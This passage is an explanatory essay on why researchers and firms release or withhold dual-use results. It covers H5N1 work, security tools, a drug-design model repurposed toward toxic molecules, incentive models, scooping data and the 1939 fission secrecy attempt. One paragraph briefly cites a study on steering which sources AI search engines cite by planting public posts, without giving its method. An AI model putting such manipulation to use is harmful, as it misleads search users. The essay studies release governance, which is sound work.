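# Incentives for releasing dual-use research: credit, publicity and responsibility

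## The release decision and who bears its costs

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The same experiment may help a vaccine maker and a weapons programme, so whoever ran it has to decide who else can see the result. Physicists faced that decision over nuclear fission in 1939 and biologists over influenza in 2012; computer security researchers and AI developers now face it routinely. "Release" here means making a result available in any form, such as a paper, code, data, the trained parameters (weights) of an AI model, or access to a running system. The researcher or firm holding the result usually makes the decision and may receive credit, press coverage, revenue or blame for it, but most of the benefit and harm falls on other people.

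The standard example from biology is H5N1 avian influenza, which often kills the people it infects. In 2012 several research groups made strains that could pass through the air between mammals. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) summarises the dispute that followed. Supporters said the work would improve disease surveillance and vaccine production, while opponents feared that an accident or a malicious reader could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent.

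In software, the clearest case is the penetration-testing tool, a program that probes a computer system for weaknesses the way an intruder would. Security staff run these tools to test their own networks, but criminals also use them against other people's. Researchers who build such tools on language models disagree about whether to release them. *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of how well AI models perform security tasks, cites teams that published their code and others that withheld the details. Happe and Cito published theirs, arguing that attackers will use language models anyway and that defenders need to prepare.

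In one example from AI, a research group changed the scoring of a generative drug-design model so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the model produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents. Nobody synthesised any of them, so the toxicity of the new structures remains a prediction. The group did show how easily a drug-design tool can be repurposed to design toxic molecules. It published that finding as a warning and withheld the operational detail.

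Governments regulate a narrower set of work. The 2012 US policy covered "dual use research of concern". *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, limits that term to life sciences research with a reasonably foreseeable and direct route to misuse. The University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* adds that the misuse must threaten broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the earlier rules. It bars federal funding for work on biological agents that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and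 recreating an extinct one. The harm can include an information hazard, which is harm that comes from knowledge itself. Purely computational work, even software that designs new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. These rules don't cover security tools or most AI research, so decisions about releasing that work depend more on the holder's own judgement and incentives.

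### What "publish or not" hides

Few releases are all or nothing. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the release decision into content, timing and distribution. They add that researchers already choose which results get a media campaign, often for practical or commercial reasons. Their longer paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), supplies most of the options below. It places publicity under distribution, but publicity deserves its own line because a releaser can change it without changing anything else.

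| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Which parts | A system anyone can run; source code; training data; a trained model; a paper in more or less detail; ideas for harmful uses |
| When | At once; on a set date; after periodic reassessment; after an outside event such as a replication; in steps from weaker to stronger versions (staged release) |
| To whom | Everyone; applicants who pass a case-by-case check; people or organisations with a recognised safety level; a trusted research community |
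| How much to promote it | No publicity; notice to selected audiences; a media campaign |

Different parts of a release help different people. Ready-made software helps attackers with almost no skill, whereas training data or a trained model helps those with some technical ability. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts can steer the sources that AI search engines cite, divides its release along these lines. It publishes its measurements, arguing that a trade in such manipulation already exists and that defenders need the numbers more than manipulators do, but withholds the templates for generating the content.

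Publishing a finding while withholding its code or data was already a known compromise in an earlier debate among computer scientists. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University argued that researchers should publish potentially harmful work with a discussion of ways to reduce the harm. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thought work should stay unpublished in rare cases. Scharre's test was whether a finding is hard to discover but easy to reproduce, because publishing such a finding removes the one real obstacle.

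The timing of a release and the audience it reaches can also vary separately. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run the model, so many people who can download it cannot use it. Synthesia, which makes synthetic video, worked only with clients it had vetted closely.

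Promoting research can be risky in itself. Ovadya and Whittlestone use "attention hazard" for research that draws attention to a dangerous idea, such as cloning a voice to defraud someone by telephone. Criminals who had never considered the method may learn of it from the news. But public concern may also push telephone companies to make number spoofing harder, so keeping the research quiet can do harm too.

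### A simple account of the decision

Suppose that a releaser expects a private gain G from releasing a result. Call the benefit to everyone else B and the expected harm to everyone else H, where expected harm is the probability of the harm times its size: a one-in-a-hundred chance of damage worth 10,000 counts as 100. The releaser feels only a share s of these effects on others, through conscience, reputation or legal liability. Release then follows when

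G + s(B − H) > 0

while the total effect on everyone, the releaser included, is

G + B − H.

If s is 1, the two expressions are identical and the releaser decides as a fair-minded outsider would, while if s is 0, the releaser considers only G. Commey gives an AI laboratory a similar objective, profit minus the share of the harm it internalises. The version here also applies the share to public benefit, because a releaser who overlooks strangers' losses may overlook their gains too.

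Two illustrations, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, show how the decision can go wrong in either direction.

| | G | B | H | s | Releaser's result | Decision | Total effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration 1 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 + 0.1 × (40 − 100) = 4 | Publish | 10 + 40 − 100 = −50 |
| Illustration 2 | −5 | 60 | 30 | 0.1 | −5 + 0.1 × (60 − 30) = −2 | Withhold | −5 + 60 − 30 = +25 |

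The first releaser publishes and leaves the world 50 worse off. The second withholds work worth 25 because they expect more blame than credit, which makes G negative. Neither needs to be malicious or mistaken about the facts.

A releaser's decision can differ widely from the one that would be best overall. Suppose a releaser gains 10 from publishing (G = 10) and counts only a tenth of the net effect on others (s = 0.1). They will publish anything that does others less than 100 of net harm, although the total effect is positive only when that harm is below 10. If the releaser instead expects to lose 5 by publishing, they will withhold anything that brings others less than 50 of net benefit, although release is worthwhile overall once that benefit exceeds 5. For example, they would publish work that does 60 of net harm in the first case and withhold work that brings 30 of net benefit in the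 second. Both decisions would reverse if s rose above one sixth. A penalty of more than 4 would also stop the first release, and a reward of more than 2 would bring about the second.

Economists call the harm that the releaser does not bear an external cost. *External Costs of Risky Health Behaviors* (Zohrabian and Philipson, 2010) defines external costs as arising "when a person does not bear all the costs of his or her behavior." In the first illustration, the external cost is 90 of the 100 units of harm. The second illustration has an external benefit, since 54 of the 60 units of benefit go to people whose interests hardly enter the decision.

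In 2007, poorly maintained drains at a laboratory site in Pirbright, England, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among livestock. As Farquhar and colleagues recount, prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments paid for the compulsory slaughter, farmers lost business, and shoppers faced higher food prices. Responsibility is probably even harder to establish when the harm comes from a published result rather than an escaped virus. Investigators can inspect a drain, but a victim of fraud will rarely learn which paper, if any, taught the fraudster the method.

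Using the same share, s, for benefit (B) and harm (H) is a simplification. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, warns that political and market incentives may favour immediate, concentrated benefits over distant, diffuse risks. A releaser under that pressure feels a larger share of B than of H and is therefore more likely to release.

Each form of release described in the previous section has its own G, B and H. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first releaser can publish the findings without the code, and that this lowers G to 8, B to 30 and H to 20. The releaser's own result rises from 4 to 9 and the total effect from −50 to +18, so the partial release serves both the releaser's interest and the public interest without any change in s. A partial release will not always work this well, because if the code was what made the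 research useful, withholding it lowers B along with H.

### What goes into the private gain

For a researcher, the net gain from a release, G, is credit for being first, publications that count towards jobs and grants, and press attention, minus the work of preparing the release and any expected blame or penalty. For a firm, G is the value of the users and outside developers it can attract and of having its technology adopted as a standard, minus the sales, secrets and lead over competitors it gives up and any liability it takes on.

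Publication rules therefore affect both what people read and what researchers study. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) models a publication process that directs attention to some results and, through researchers' private rewards, influences which studies they undertake. Funders can also impose penalties. Under the July 2026 policy, a researcher or institution that commits a breach can lose eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

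A firm's G depends heavily on the alternative to release. A company that can sell access to a model through its own servers gives up some of that income when it publishes the weights. Commey argues that such a company may hold back more than the public interest warrants, because it keeps the income from restricting access but doesn't bear the loss to outside defenders. He also sees a risk of firms releasing too much when open release wins users or drives down the price of a competitor's product while third parties bear the harm from misuse. Firms can benefit even from papers that earn nothing directly. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) finds that they are likely to benefit when academics build on their published research, but it covers only work that firms had already published, so it cannot show that they gain more from publishing than from secrecy.

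Outsiders seldom see G or s. A refusal to release may reflect a large H or a firm's wish to protect its sales, and Crootof's "pretext problem" is that a firm protecting its sales can appear to be preventing harm. She proposes that researchers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether their reasons are sound.

### What the account leaves out

The formula needs a number for H, which is rarely known. During the H5N1 controversy, the US government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks and benefits of such experiments. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents, which analysts can estimate step by step along a chain of events, but described the benefits only in words. Farquhar and colleagues regard B as harder to estimate because nobody can list in advance what a discovery might lead to. They cite the reconstruction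 of the 1918 influenza virus, which critics faulted for promising vague benefits and which its authors later credited with helping to manage the 2009 pandemic. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing risks against benefits.

One response is to weigh confidence separately. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, holds that for a given level of risk, release becomes more acceptable as confidence in the expected benefits grows. Waiting also has a value that G + s(B − H) leaves out, because a researcher can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. Crootof accepts this asymmetry but cautions that a strict rule of precaution would also block a great deal of useful work.

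Professional duty fits the formula poorly. A high s can represent a researcher who cares about strangers, but many people see duty as a limit rather than another quantity to trade, and there are some results they would not publish for any G. Codes of conduct for scientists partly work this way. Duty can also favour openness. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, calls for restricting dissemination where misuse is likely and endangers public health or safety, but it also calls for AI research to remain "open and accessible to all". Whittlestone and Ovadya start from this conflict.

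The largest omission is other people who hold, or will soon hold, the same result. H should count only the harm that release adds, which is smaller if attackers would have obtained the capability anyway. In Commey's model, well-resourced adversaries find a substitute at an illustrative rate of 0.95 a year. At that rate, about 61 per cent of them would have one within twelve months, and release would add the capability only for the remaining 39 per cent at that date. Casual attackers with no other source would gain nearly all of the capability from release. Because the rate is assumed rather than measured, a releaser who argues that someone else would have published the result still has to show who would have done so and how soon.

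Rivals affect the release decision even when researchers have no private gain at stake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who care only about the common good (G = 0 and s = 1) and find that they still act too often when each can act alone on a fallible estimate of the action's value. When researchers do stand to gain privately, a rival also changes that gain, because a researcher who waits for a safer moment may be beaten to publication.

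## Credit for being first

Scientists credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first. They call this recognition priority, and say they have been "scooped" when a rival publishes the same result before them. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) draws on two older accounts of this custom. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that the only property right a scientist keeps in a discovery is other people's recognition of having made it. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David suggested in 1994 that second place might earn so little because the second team to publish cannot prove it would have reached the result without reading the first team's paper.

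A scientist can claim priority only by disclosing the result, so the rule rewards openness and penalizes delay. That suits most basic science, where discoveries are hard to sell and researchers might otherwise have little reason to share them. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill explains that academics need recognition for new discoveries to earn a salary. With dual-use research, though, the same rule discourages caution. A researcher who holds a paper back for six months to consult security experts may lose part of the private gain, G, to a rival who didn't consult any. The physicists who debated in 1939 whether to withhold their fission results ran the same risk.

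The reward for openness also comes only at the end of a project. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, tend to keep their work secret until then, because a structure is expensive to solve and easy to copy. In Hill and Stein's survey of the field, 80 per cent of respondents said they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them.

### How much a scooped team loses

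Economic models of research races usually assume that the winner takes everything. Testing that assumption is difficult because many scooped teams abandon their projects without publishing. Hill and Stein got around this by using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures. Journals require authors to deposit a structure there before publishing a paper about it. The archive keeps the deposit confidential, usually for two to six months, and releases it when the paper appears, or after a year if no paper does. It also groups proteins by the similarity of their amino acid chains, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had solved the same protein or a nearly identical one.

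Hill and Stein counted a team as scooped if a rival's structure became public after the team had deposited its own structure but before that structure was released. The losing team had therefore finished its work without seeing the winner's. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

In one of them, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University solved the structure of the same enzyme complex. Leiden had collected its experimental data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure in March 2013, a week before Leiden, and the archive released Irvine's structure two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

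Across all the races, scooped projects received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years than the projects that beat them, which still left them with about 44 per cent of the pair's combined citations. Scooped teams were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish than winners, 88 per cent of whom published. Their chance of publishing in one of the ten leading journals was about a fifth lower.

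Journal placement accounts for most of the lost citations. Where both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped paper received 16 per cent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 per cent when Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Editors and reviewers therefore seem to impose more of the penalty than readers do. Of the scooped papers that appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 per cent were already under review when the rival's structure came out. Hill and Stein infer that top journals rarely accept a paper submitted after a rival has published, though they could not observe rejections directly.

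The penalty also depends on how far behind the loser finishes. Projects released within a month of the winner received as many citations as the winner, while those released eight months later received about half as many. Some of that difference may arise because teams with weaker projects take longer to publish them.

Being scooped can also reduce citations to a scientist's other papers. Over the next five years, scientists on scooped teams received 20 per cent fewer of these citations, and those early in their careers received 34 per cent fewer. When a well-known laboratory scooped a less known one, it received 65 per cent of the pair's citations. When the less known laboratory finished first, it received only 46 per cent, so a team could win the race and still be cited less than its better-known rival.

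These comparisons would be misleading if stronger teams always won. Winners were slightly more likely to come from top-ranked universities, but adjusting for the teams' location, experience and publication record barely changed the estimates. Chance events in the laboratory and in peer review seem to decide many close races.

Scientists expect the consequences of being scooped to be much worse than they are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then that a rival had published the same result in *Science*. The table compares their answers with the archive's records for all projects and for those closest to the imagined case.

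| | Scientists' estimate | Measured, all projects | Measured, closest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, between submission and publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the scooped team still publishes | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by the scooped team | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

Only 9 per cent of the invited scientists replied, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein's structure. Even so, the gap is large, and a researcher deciding whether to delay a paper will act on the loss they expect.

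### Why researchers rush promising work

A second study, Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examines what the fear of losing does to the research itself. It starts from a model in which a scientist has begun a project and must decide how long to work on it before publishing. The scientist chooses the time m that maximises

P × Q(m) × e^(−rm) × [πa + (1 − π)b].

P is the project's potential, the acclaim a perfect version would bring. Q(m) is the share of that potential the finished work achieves, which rises with time. The term e^(−rm) discounts later rewards at rate r. The bracket is the expected share of credit, where π is the probability of finishing first, a is the share for first place and b is the smaller share for second. Extra time improves the work but lowers the chance of finishing first.

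The best m is shorter when first place earns much more than second, or when a rival is more likely to be working on the same project. Because promising projects attract more rivals, the model predicts that scientists will rush the projects that matter most, even though one might expect them to take the most care over those.

To test this, Hill and Stein used facts researchers knew beforehand, such as the organism a protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They measured quality with technical scores that the archive calculates or checks, including how finely the X-ray data resolve the structure and how well the proposed model fits data the scientists had set aside. These scores reflect how well a team did the work and do not depend on the protein's importance.

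They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The promising proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality scores were about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The difficulty of solving promising proteins seems to explain only part of the quality gap. Adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecule reduced the gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein structure as possible. These groups depend much less on priority, and published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other researchers. If difficulty explained the whole gap, their scores should have fallen just as much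 on promising proteins. They fell by only about 0.3 standard deviations, and the groups spent longer on those proteins instead of hurrying. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining difference of 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, since the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition as well.

A survey experiment supports this. Structural biologists who read that a rival was probably working on a similar project said they would finish in 11 months, while those who read that a rival was unlikely said 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks before submission. The questionnaire listed six checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing code, none of which concerned misuse. Researchers in a race would probably cut a misuse review at least as readily as these checks, because it takes time and adds nothing to the quality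 that earns citations, but the experiment did not test this.

Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to grow new crystals and repeat the whole experiment, which typically cost $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. Later work can't undo the release of a dangerous result the way it can replace a poor structure.

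### What six months of waiting costs

The measured penalty makes it possible to estimate what restraint costs a researcher. Suppose a team has finished a dual-use paper and is considering a delay. Assume that rivals with the same result arrive at a steady rate of 0.1 a month, or roughly a one-in-ten chance each month. The rate is an assumption chosen for illustration. The chance that a rival publishes within T months is then

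1 − e^(−0.1T).

For six months this is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 per cent. Multiplying by the measured penalty of 21 per cent gives an expected loss of about 9 per cent of the paper's citations. With the feared penalty of 59 per cent, the expected loss is 27 per cent.

A single average penalty does not show how the loss grows as a team finishes further behind. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the loss is zero for a team that publishes within a month of its rival, then rises linearly to 50 per cent at eight months and stays there. It also assumes that the team keeps to its planned date after the rival publishes.

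| Delay | Chance that a rival publishes first | Expected loss at the measured 21% | Expected loss at the feared 59% | Expected loss if the penalty grows with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 months | 26% | 5% | 15% | 1% |
| 6 months | 45% | 9% | 27% | 8% |
| 12 months | 70% | 15% | 41% | 26% |

Under these assumptions, researchers who pause for a few weeks to get outside advice lose almost no credit, while a year's delay can lose them a quarter of it.

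The result depends heavily on the arrival rate. In the protein archive, only 3 per cent of projects were scooped between deposit and release. If that interval averages four months, the rate is about 0.008 a month, and waiting six months reduces a paper's citations by about 1 per cent. The scientists guessed 27 per cent, which implies a rate of about 0.08, so the assumed rate of 0.1 is much closer to their guess than to the archive's rate. A team working on a problem that everyone in its field considers important would face a higher rate than average.

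Exaggerated fears can change the decision. Suppose a researcher has a private gain of 10, all of which varies with citations, and counts a tenth of the effect on other people (s = 0.1). At the measured penalty, a six-month delay reduces the researcher's gain by about 0.9, so they will wait if this spares others more than about 9 units of net harm. At the feared penalty, the delay reduces the gain by 2.7, so they will wait only if this spares others more than 27 units. A researcher who knew the measured penalty would therefore accept a delay that prevents 15 units of harm, but one who shared the common fear would not. Much of the lost credit passes to the rival, so society loses much less than the researcher does.

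### How far this applies to AI

Hill and Stein give three conditions that another field would have to meet to show the same pattern. Researchers must be able to agree in advance on which projects are promising, finishing second must carry a real penalty, and extra time must improve the work. Much of AI research probably meets the first condition, because researchers can see from public benchmarks which results would attract attention. The other two are less certain. A few more weeks may improve an evaluation or a proof but may add little to a result that depends on one large training run.

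AI researchers commonly post a preprint, a paper that has not yet passed peer review, within days of finishing it, and rivals often match a result soon afterwards. This should raise the arrival rate. At 0.3 a month, a six-month delay would mean an 83 per cent chance of being beaten to publication, and the expected loss at the 21 per cent penalty would double to about 18 per cent. The public would also gain less from the delay, because the same capability would probably appear anyway.

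Fast preprints could also reduce the penalty for coming second. Top journals in structural biology take about 120 days to accept a paper, so a team that has not yet submitted when its rival publishes is likely to publish months later. An AI team with a finished manuscript can post it the same week. If delay affects credit in AI as it does in structural biology, a team that trails by less than a month may lose little or no credit. Such a team could hold its paper until a rival published, then release it soon after, when it would add less to the danger. The team would still need reviewers to treat the two papers as independent work.

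Neither of Hill and Stein's studies measures these effects in machine learning. Their protein data end by 2018, and their survey experiment, which drew 8,237 responses from ten fields, did not include computer science. Researchers in all ten fields said they would finish sooner if they expected a rival, so a similar response in AI is plausible, but the survey does not show how large it would be.

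Measuring the penalty in AI would also be harder. The protein archive records when each team finished, even if the team never publishes, whereas a preprint server records only when a paper becomes public. Another method, which Hill and Stein credit to Michaël Bikard, is to look for pairs of similar papers that other authors often cite together. This would miss the races that matter most here, in which one team took nearly all the credit or the other gave up. For now, the 21 per cent figure, which was measured for protein structures, is only a rough guide for AI.

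### The case for rewarding disclosure

Publication lets other scientists check a result and build on it, as happened in the protein races. Hill and Stein compared teams that were scooped after collecting their data but before finishing their analysis with teams that were scooped later. They found that the first group was more likely to use a technique that solves a structure by starting from a similar, known one. These teams also added more proteins to their papers and wrote more about what the proteins do. Their papers took 1.4 years longer, but the winner's disclosure had given them a reason to do more than repeat its work. If the winner had kept its structure secret, they might have spent that time solving the same problem again.

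The history of the archive suggests that scientists will not share enough without a reward or a requirement. For years its managers tried persuasion, public appeals and prize draws, with limited success. Deposits became routine only after journals required them for publication, and so for credit. Hill sees a drawback in the rush to publish, but he told Kellogg Insight that scientists should have an incentive to publish their results. He wants a better balance, and points to the structural-genomics programme, which paid laboratories to work through lists of proteins without pressing them to write many papers.

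The rule is a problem for dual-use research because it gives the same credit whoever reads the paper, and citation counts are not adjusted for harm. A dated, confidential record could in principle let a researcher keep priority without publishing, and it would address Dasgupta and David's point about proof. But outsiders could not check the work or build on it until the researcher released the details.

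## Why one refusal can undo joint restraint

In March 1939, a few nuclear physicists tried to keep early results on chain reactions out of print and proposed a dated, confidential record of this kind. Physicists in the United States and Britain backed the plan, but a team in Paris refused, and within weeks everyone was publishing again. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructed the episode from the physicists' letters and from interviews with them.

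### The attempt of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases neutrons that break up more nuclei. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in a few countries should share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists found secrecy alien, and they suspected Szilard, who had patented his ideas, of wanting money.

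In January 1939 Szilard learned that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. A chain reaction would be possible only if fission released enough new neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi answered his first plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility while he took it to mean preparing for it.

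On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, warning that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". But he called the letter "merely a precaution" and promised to cable if American physicists decided to act. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's collaborators, later recalled that the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, so they published. Their note in *Nature* in mid-March reported that fission releases neutrons.

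The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction seem only just possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and arranged for the journal to delay publication.

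When Fermi heard about the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also expected the French to give in if Columbia held out, since the Americans could read French results without revealing their own. The two men left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

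While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Hans Halban, the third member of the Paris team, on 31 March. He proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists supported the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, but he still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

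Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work was harmless and that the group had since agreed to cooperate. Joliot cabled back that he favoured publishing. Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. According to Szilard, Pegram was partly misinformed. Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard himself had sent them to that physicist under a pledge of secrecy.

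On 22 April *Nature* printed the French note, which estimated three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Weart concludes that the note prompted officially supported research on nuclear energy in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

### Why the French refused

Weart drew the French team's reasons for refusing largely from its members' later recollections. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The team also feared that rivals who published would eclipse them. Unless they published first, they might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected to arrive well before any bomb. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes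 of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Even if every laboratory complied, the team expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

A mistaken press release probably made matters worse. On 16 March Science Service, an American news agency, described the French discovery as confirming something the Washington group had announced in February. The Washington group had seen only delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus emit some seconds later, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. Weart thinks the French very likely saw this release. If so, they would have read that the secret was out and that someone else had the credit for their discovery.

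Joliot gave Szilard a shorter explanation in a letter dated 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons, but that other laboratories were working on the problem and journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy fission might yield. He called these his only reasons. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. He did not mention money or the fear of being eclipsed. The letter is better evidence than memories recorded years later, but Joliot was writing to a competitor and had little reason to admit either worry.

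Smyth gives another explanation in the US government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945). He attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* whose authors had submitted it before all the Americans had joined the agreement. He was probably thinking of the Washington group's paper, although the French cable referred to newspaper reports. All three accounts suggest that the French doubted whether other laboratories would keep quiet.

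### What changed in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, mostly kept publishing. Szilard continued to argue for restraint. He wrote to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's new uranium committee, that withholding a paper was a sacrifice for a physicist "who has not yet made a name for himself". He argued that nobody should ask for that sacrifice without offering compensation, perhaps an addition to the physicist's university salary from a special fund. Weart presumes that Szilard was responding to objections from younger men at Columbia.

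Szilard's proposal would have replaced part of the private gain, G, that a researcher gives up by staying silent. The money would have gone to the people with the most to lose, unlike Fermi, who already had a Nobel Prize and could wait. But the committee did almost nothing. At its April 1940 meeting, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun to do so. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a reactor made of uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, and asked the editor to delay printing. He also used the paper as leverage: with Albert Einstein's help, he told the government that it would appear unless officials asked him to withhold it and took some action on uranium research.

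That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactor they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, and carbon proved suitable. When Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when Pegram made the same request. Later in 1940, German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it.

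Weart writes that if the Americans had published their value, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". His caution is justified, because the German physicists would have had to trust an American figure over their own and then find the money and materials for a reactor, and even then they would have been a long way from a bomb.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin created a more durable arrangement that spring, though no law required anyone to take part. Through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, he helped set up a committee to review papers of possible military interest, and he chaired its subcommittee on uranium. As Smyth describes it, journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to the other members and then told the editors whether to publish. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number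 of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Authors would therefore keep their claim to have been first and receive some public credit for waiting.

A damaging paper helped Breit's case for censorship. In the *Physical Review* of 15 June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported that they had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Louis Turner of Princeton had just predicted that this process would lead to another element, later named plutonium, that could undergo fission, but Szilard had persuaded him to delay his paper. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission, and physicists as far away as Britain protested when their paper appeared. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such censorship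 six months earlier, but they were now "essentially on a war basis". Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

The journal largely kept Breit's promise of later publication. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters from the spring of 1946 in which *Physical Review* editor John Tate listed 18 withheld papers. Many of these papers appeared that April, including two on the discovery of plutonium that had reached the journal in early 1941. Two of their authors, Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, so they still received recognition for it despite the five-year delay. Szilard's reactor paper instead became a declassified government report.

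### The unilateralist's curse

In 1939 several laboratories held similar results, and any one of them could publish alone. Bostrom and colleagues call the danger in such situations the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N groups each estimate the value of a release to everyone. The estimates contain random errors, and each group releases if its own estimate is positive. Suppose that the release would in fact do net harm, and that each group has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. If the groups' errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one releases is

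P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table uses an illustrative value of 10 per cent for p. Its last column shows how rarely each group would have to err to keep the overall risk at 10 per cent.

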